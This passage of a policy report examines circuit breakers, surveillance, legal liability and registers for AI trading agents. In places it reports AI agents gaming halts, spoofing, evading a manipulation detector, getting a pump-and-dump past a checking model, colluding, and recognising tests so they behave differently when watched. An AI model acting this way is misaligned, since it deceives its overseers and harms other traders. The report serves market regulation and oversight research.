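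The same simulation suggests that slower agents are safer. The 2010-style crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in every run when the agents shared the same interval, but in only 13% of runs when each had its own interval of between one and ten minutes. With 600 agents on individual intervals, the headline still caused a crash in 97% of runs.

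This favours delays that differ between agents. If every order waits one minute, a wave of sales arrives a minute later and is just as concentrated. If each order waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, sales that would have arrived over four minutes spread out over about 14 minutes. But the delay must not apply to cancellations, or market makers would be stuck with outdated quotes.

Delays are less useful for letting people approve what agents do. Someone who needs 30 seconds to check a purchase can check 120 an hour, so a marketplace with 10,000 purchases an hour would need 84 such people, however long each purchase is delayed. A delay could still give one person time to notice a strange pattern and stop a whole group of agents.

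### What would replace the price

A stock market circuit breaker can use as its trigger an index that everyone accepts and that updates every second. An economy in which agents sell research, repairs or computing power has no such index. A jump in a single price may only reflect higher demand, as when pipes freeze and more people need plumbers.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose other triggers in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They imagine agents trading inside a controlled market partly separate from the rest of the economy. Its circuit breakers would react to sudden increases in transactions between agents, to one group taking over an unusual share of a resource, or to agents creating new tools unusually fast. This resembles Chen's advice to look for direct signs of disorder.

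Healthy activity can look like a dangerous cascade. For example, transactions also surge when concert tickets go on sale. If dangerous cascades occurred on one day in 1,000, a trigger that detected 95% of them but also went off on 1% of ordinary days would cause about ten false halts for every justified one.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a gradual response. The market would first charge specific agents more for each transaction or limit how many requests they can make. It would pause all non-essential activity only for a serious problem, and trading would resume fully once overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This would make false alarms less disruptive, but someone would have to decide which work is essential, and agents would have a reason to describe their own work as essential.

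### What a halt would cost

A pension fund loses little if it has to wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a restaurant order or a request for emergency repairs may be worthless by then. Agents also often work in several steps, and if a halt comes after an agent has booked a flight but before it has booked the hotel, the customer may be worse off than with no trip at all. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping an agent also means finding and stopping the tasks it has passed on to other agents, and that the market needs a safe way to restart them.

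A full halt can be the wrong choice even when the danger is real. Suppose a marketplace handles 10,000 purchases an hour, each worth $5 to the people involved. An hour's halt would lose them all, at a cost of $50,000. If there is a 2% chance that a cascade has begun that would do $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $20,000, which is less than the cost of the halt. Limiting only the fastest agents would be worthwhile if it cost $10,000 and prevented 80% of the expected damage, or $16,000.

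### Who could order one

All US stock exchanges can halt trading at once because they have adopted the same rule. Agents that trade services may have no common rule-maker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by how much governance the agents share. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop or delay any of them. If several organisations use a shared platform, each can stop only its own agents, and a general halt has to be part of the rules they agreed to. On the open internet there is no central authority, so if one marketplace stopped trading, agents could move to another.

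Companies that provide the underlying models or process payments could still stop many agents. But this could also interrupt unrelated services, since the same model may be answering patients' questions as well as trading, and it would give a private company a power that exchanges share with public regulators.

Central banks have started to consider such controls for financial markets. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets might need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question to explore in simulations, not as a proposal. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, which would reduce the need for a halt. To stop only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from the agents.

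The summary of the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats advances in AI mainly as a cyber and operational risk. The November edition's summary adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. That passage doesn't name the incidents, and it connects them to cyber security and to firms' reliance on the same technology providers. It therefore supports Breeden's general concern but is not evidence that agents have disrupted trading.

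### Whether agents would learn to see a halt coming

The magnet effect requires only that traders dislike being caught in a halt and can tell when one is near. Suppose an agent loses 10 if it is caught and 2 if it finishes its business early, on worse terms. When the chance of a halt is 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 1, so the agent waits. When the chance is 30%, the expected loss is 3, so it rushes. If the trigger is the number of transactions, rushing brings the halt closer. A Q-learning agent could learn to rush after enough halts. An agent built on a language model might rush the first time, since its training data probably included material about circuit breakers.

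Agents could also set off a halt deliberately. An agent about to lose an auction might flood the market with small transactions to stop the auction, if the fees cost less than the auction is worth. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of monitoring from all agents to prevent such gaming. That may work for a while, but agents could work out the trigger from past halts. Honest businesses also need to know roughly when a market might close, and the US triggers are public.

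Some controls give agents less reason to act early. If an agent stops trading when it reaches a private loss limit, it is no longer a potential seller, so other agents gain nothing by selling first. They do gain if the limit forces the agent to sell its holdings, which is another reason to prefer limits that only stop it from trading.

Wang and Saxena's simulation can't show how strong the effect would be, because its agents had no information about the freeze and couldn't learn to expect it. A better test would use agents trained in a market where the breaker is already active. Chen and colleagues warn in a 2017 draft that regulators who rely on data from before a breaker existed can badly underestimate how often it will trip and be tempted to set it too tight.

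## Surveillance, detection and responsibility

A halt can interrupt harmful trading, but it doesn't show who caused the trouble or deter anyone from causing it again. That requires someone to find the strategy in the trading records and a person or firm to answer for it. Both are harder when a program has worked out the strategy by itself.

### From an order record to a charge

Exchanges and brokers record the price, size and time of each order, along with any later change, cancellation or trade. Surveillance software searches these records for suspicious sequences, such as a large sell order that disappears just after the same account has bought a few shares. Each match raises an alert, and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as news that made the large order unsafe. If the analyst finds none, investigators ask for emails, chat messages and code to find out what the trader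 meant to do. A regulator can then bring a civil case, or prosecutors can bring a criminal one.

One suspicious sequence is weak evidence of spoofing, so analysts look for repetition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of honest traders' large orders produce the suspicious sequence, compared with 90% of spoofers' orders. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a spoofer, an account that produces the sequence once has only about a 0.5% chance of belonging to a spoofer. If its first five large orders all produce the sequence, the chance rises to about 65%. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the five orders as independent, when an honest program that reacts the same way every time could also produce five in a row.

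Investigators also need evidence of what the trader was thinking. In Navinder Sarao's case, that evidence included his requests to a programmer, but the charges still came five years after the Flash Crash. A learning agent may leave no such message. Investigators would instead need its reward formula, its training data, the results of any tests and the exact version that was trading that day, which the firm may not have kept. A language-model agent's notes could also help, but they are weaker evidence than a person's email because they may not give the real reason for a trade.

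### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In the United States, order records for shares and share options go into one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Global Relay's *CAT might not have nine lives after Eleventh Circuit rules against funding* traces the database to the Flash Crash of 2010, when regulators had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC ordered the database in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The database records each order's path from the customer's broker through every exchange it reaches, until the order trades or the sender cancels it. An investigator can therefore connect a purchase on one exchange with cancelled orders on another.

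The CAT wouldn't have caught Sarao, because he traded futures, which it doesn't cover. It also links orders to accounts, not to the models that generated them. If 5,000 customers' agents ran on the same language model and all sold a share within a minute, the database would show the sales but not that the agents shared a model.

The CAT's funding has been in dispute for years. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports that projected costs had passed $248 million before a series of cuts lowered the 2025 forecast to roughly $196 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for sharing the costs but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).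 FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the main problem was that the SEC hadn't properly justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The court delayed the effect of its ruling to give the SEC time for an economic analysis, Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported.

The SEC has since approved a two-year interim plan that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. At a total cost of $196 million a year, brokers would pay about $131 million. Citadel Securities and a trade group, the American Securities Association, returned to the same court to challenge the SEC's order and asked it to suspend the order. SIFMA, a larger industry association, supported both requests in its *Motion for Leave to File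 Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, filed a brief on the same side in May.

Meanwhile, the database keeps running on a smaller budget. In February 2026, the SEC refused to immediately stop its operators from spending money collected under the old plan (Corso, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*, 2026). A month later, the agency said it had cut up to $94.1 million from the 2025 budget and was still reviewing the whole system (MLex, *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million from 2025 CAT*, 2026).

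Privacy is the other objection. In *Victory for liberty*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, called the CAT one of the "most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector", because the government can follow every order an ordinary investor places. The SEC partly answered this in 2025 by letting brokers leave out individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators can still see that one customer placed a set of orders, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. That seems a good compromise, because finding manipulation depends much more on linking orders than on knowing names.

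### Manipulators that learn to look honest

A detector trained on past cases can miss a manipulation strategy that has been changed to look different. In 2020, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman studied this problem using a simulated market, which produced order records from a spoofer and from an honest market maker. They trained one neural network to alter the spoofer's orders so that they resembled the market maker's but still misled other traders, and a second to tell the altered orders from the market maker's. The two networks were trained against each other, so each had to adapt as the other improved.

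The altered orders looked like the market maker's quotes and quite unlike the original spoofing, but they were less effective, probably partly because honest orders are risky to imitate. Suppose a spoofer gains $300 each time its fake orders move the price and loses $1,000 whenever one of them trades by accident. If it cancels quickly, an accidental trade happens 1% of the time and it makes $290 on average. If it leaves orders in place as long as a market maker would, the chance might rise to 20%, cutting its average profit to $100. A detector can therefore be useful even when manipulators learn to evade it, because evasion reduces their profit.

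Regulators can also use the method to generate kinds of manipulation that nobody has tried yet and train their detectors on them. The experiment probably makes evasion look easier than it is, since a real trader can't normally test thousands of orders against the regulator's detector. That protection would disappear if firms could buy the same detector for their own compliance checks. An agent trained with the detector in its reward, as Byrd's was, could then learn what the detector missed.

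### When each transaction looks ordinary

Some schemes are hard to detect from any single transaction. In a pump-and-dump, for example, different agents can launch a token, praise it and sell it, and all three actions are common on cryptocurrency exchanges.

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated such an exchange with ten agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents could trade, message one another and create tokens. Their instructions gave them roles, including a rich trader with $500,000, who was to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and three small investors with $10,000 each, who tended to believe confident messages. In four of the eight runs, another language model checked every financial request and could allow, flag or block it. Flagged requests still went to the exchange.

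The check flagged most of the requests it classed as suspicious and blocked fewer. In the run that Li and colleagues reconstructed most fully, agents planned privately and promoted a token publicly, and a follower took a position in it. The check repeatedly blocked the organiser's attempts to exit. A later request went through, and the organiser's token balance changed in the same round. The researchers could see the scheme only when they compared messages, holdings and requests.

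The study can't show that agents would invent such a scheme, because their instructions described it. The checker also had very little information, only a few of the requesting agent's earlier messages and none from the other agents, so a better-informed one might have done much better. The records don't establish that the last request caused the change in balance, or that anyone lost money. But the basic point holds for any check that examines requests separately. In the earlier spoofing calculation, a single account with five suspicious sequences would look probably guilty, but five accounts with one each would all look almost certainly innocent.

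Investigators can combine the accounts if they know that one person owns them. But if five independent owners' agents have merely learned the same habit, combining their records would make them look as if they were conspiring. Reading agents' private messages would help to distinguish the two cases, but it would intrude on the privacy of everyone whose agents are doing nothing wrong. It might also not be enough, because agents may develop signals that people can't interpret, as Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024).

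### Whose intention?

Investigators who find a harmful pattern must still show that it broke a rule. Much of US law on manipulation depends on the trader's state of mind, while the EU's Market Abuse Regulation can also prohibit conduct based on its effect.

| Rule | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures | The trader meant to cancel the order before it traded |
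| US ban on manipulating futures prices | The trader could influence the price, meant to make it artificial and succeeded |
| US ban on deceptive or manipulative schemes in futures | The trader acted intentionally or recklessly |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | The order gave, or was likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price, or held the price at an artificial level |
| EU criminal law on market manipulation | The trader acted intentionally |

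Nobody told Byrd's spoofing agent to spoof, so US authorities would have trouble proving that anyone meant to cancel the orders, and under CFTC guidance recklessness isn't enough for spoofing. They would have a better case under the rule on manipulative schemes if the owner had seen the agent spoof in tests and used it anyway. Under the EU regulation, regulators could start from the misleading orders themselves. The owner would then have to show that the orders had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice the regulator accepts.

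The EU approach seems better suited to learning agents, but it leaves honest traders less certain whether their conduct is legal. A market maker that posts large quotes and withdraws them when the market turns can also mislead people about how much there is to buy. If regulators treated every such withdrawal as suspect, market makers might post smaller quotes, which would reduce liquidity for everyone.

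An effects test also needs a benchmark price. In the trading simulations by Dou and colleagues, colluding agents distorted the price without fake orders, by trading less than competing agents would have. The researchers could measure the distortion because they had written the rules of the market, but a regulator of a real market would know neither the asset's true value nor the competitive price.

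### Goldstein's argument and the reply

Goldstein thinks the rules on collusion fit learning agents badly for a similar reason. Regulators look for explicit communication or intent, which is a useful test for human traders because they would struggle to collude for long without talking. Learning agents can reach the same result through trial and error, so a regulator who waits for evidence of communication or intent may never act. Goldstein concludes that the approach may have to change, especially for coordinated manipulation.

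He doesn't set out a replacement. Punishing high profits would be a poor one, because a firm can earn them through better information and can't easily obey a rule against outcomes it can't measure. Regulating the precautions taken by people who deploy agents is more practical. A regulator can then check whether a firm tested, limited and monitored its agent, without having to work out what the agent "intended".

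Such duties already exist for trading algorithms, and regulators have enforced them without proving intent. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million under the Market Access Rule because its controls were inadequate, although nobody at the firm wanted its system to send millions of unwanted orders. The fine was small compared with Knight's own loss, but a fine matters much more when the losses from a harmful strategy fall on other people, as they often do.

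Hall made the fullest case for applying this approach to AI in his 2024 speech, which he described as a thought experiment about future systems. In his view, "the buck stops with the manager". If a manager chooses a complicated model over a simpler one and the difference causes harm, that difference is the manager's responsibility. The manager also can't use a simplified explanation of the model as an excuse, because models that behave differently can share the same explanation.

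He wanted firms to do several things:

- Train agents extensively and test them in simulated markets with other agents.
- Build the regulator's rule book into training, and keep reinforcing it so that the agent doesn't forget it.
- Search for unusual conditions in which the agent starts to amplify a shock.
- Repeat the tests, because other agents can change what it learns.
- Monitor its trading constantly, with risk limits and a kill switch.

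He also wanted tests of whether an agent valued compliance itself or only avoided getting caught. This is the hardest part of the plan, because an agent that can recognise a test may pass it and behave differently in the market. Fable 5.2's vending-machine run, in which the model treated complaints as exam questions, shows that this is plausible. A simpler alternative, which Hall understood to be current practice, is to use deep learning to find trading signals and then build them into a conventional algorithm that people can predict more easily.

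In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He discussed trading agents in *Principals and Agents* in November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

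Holding deployers responsible works best when a single firm could have found the problem, and less well when the damage appears only once many firms' agents interact. Suppose a market can absorb 100 agents selling at once but not 400. Four brokers with 100 agents each could all test carefully, find nothing wrong and still cause a crash together. Two firms that trained their agents separately also could not know how the agents would respond to each other. Somebody would have to test the agents jointly, but competitors have good reasons not to show each other their strategies.

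It is also unclear who the deployer is when a customer uses a ready-made agent. The customer chooses the goal, the broker sets the limits, and an AI company supplies the model. The customer can usually test only a few trades. The broker can see thousands of agents at once and stop them, so it seems best for the broker to have most of the duty to supervise. The AI company would answer for faults in the model that the broker couldn't have discovered.

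British officials have been moving towards this emphasis on overall responsibility. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, considered overall responsibility more important than having a person in the loop. That makes sense at trading speed, where nobody can review each order properly. But firms may not know what this responsibility requires. The UK conduct regulator has published findings on good practice in AI, and in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, a lawyer's response to them, Rundle (2026) argues that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. The Bank of England has acknowledged that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England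 warns AI agents could need new rules*.

### Identifiers, registers and licences

Several proposals would make it easier to find out which agent did something and who owns it. Their status varies a good deal.

| Measure | Status | Privacy cost | Barrier to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for trading algorithms | In use in the EU and India | Low for firms; higher for individual investors | Reporting costs |
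| Registers or licences for algorithmic traders | In use in some countries | Regulators may see trade secrets | Fixed costs, which hit small firms hardest |
| Identifiers for AI agents in general | Mostly on paper | Could link everything a person's agents do | Depends on who issues them |
| Automatic checks on agents' payments and trades | Companies sell them; Li and colleagues tested one in simulation | The provider sees each request | Low |
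| Monitoring agents run by regulators | On paper | Regulators receive data from many firms | Firms must build and maintain data feeds |

Financial markets have the most experience with registration. Since 2018, trading firms in the EU have had to record which algorithm made an investment decision and which one executed it. Germany has required licences for high-frequency traders since 2013. Under rules that India's regulator issued in 2025, exchanges register the algorithms that individual investors use and give each one an identifier. These systems show that registration is practical, but not that it helps to catch manipulation that an agent has learned.

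A register of agents would be most useful for algorithmic collisions, in which programs that each work as their owners intended do harm together. If the register recorded which model each agent used, investigators could discover, for example, that 80% of the sales in a crash came from agents using the same model. But a learning agent keeps changing after registration, and registering every version would be impractical, so the register would have to cover the model, the reward or instructions, and the limits on what the agent can do.

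In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed that some automated traders register and keep their source code open to inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that this would put their trade secrets at risk, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020. A learning agent's source code would reveal less about its strategy than firms feared or investigators would want, because most of that strategy is in the numerical values it has learned.

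Licences also favour large firms. If testing and registration cost $200,000 a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a firm that takes in $100 million and 40% for one that takes in $500,000. Small firms might give up their own agents and use one of a few licensed products, which would make traders' mistakes more alike. Exempting small deployers would avoid some of this, but 1,000 exempt deployers using the same model can still move a price together.

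Outside finance, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, described how identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring could work for AI agents. An identifier attached to an agent's messages and purchases would let others know they were dealing with an AI and could help an investigator trace the owner. Existing technical standards for proving an agent's identity don't make anyone responsible for what the agent does.

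An identifier helps little if one person can obtain 50 of them and pretend to be 50 competitors, so each one has to be traceable to a verified owner. This reduces privacy, because a person's agents might book medical appointments as well as buy shares. A registrar could give each agent a pseudonym and reveal the owner only under a court order. That would keep owners' identities from ordinary sellers, but the registrar's list of owners would be a target for hackers, and the registrar could shut a business out of the market by refusing to register its agents.

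### Monitoring agents run by regulators

*The Agentic Regulator* proposes four layers of control. Small modules beside each trading model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds. The firm would run a second layer to enforce its policies and the law in each country. Regulators would run their own agents, which would receive anonymised data from many firms and look for signs of collusion or instability. Independent auditors would check the other three layers. The paper includes a case study on spoofing, but no regulator has tried the full system in a live market.

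The third layer would fill a gap, because a firm can't see its competitors' agents. But its anonymised data would have to keep the links between accounts. Otherwise, a scheme by one owner with five accounts would look like five unrelated traders. Stable pseudonyms would keep those links while hiding names, much as the CAT now does for individuals. Cost could also be a problem, because firms have fought for years over who should pay for the CAT's order records, and regulators would be asking them for more sensitive data.

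A monitoring agent built on the same language model as the traders might believe the same false headline and treat panicked selling as a sensible response to news. The paper recommends using different kinds of monitors, including simple programs with fixed rules, and spreading control among several bodies so that an attacker who takes over one monitor can't disable the rest. As with traders, variety would help only if the monitors' errors differ, and the regulator would have to test that too.
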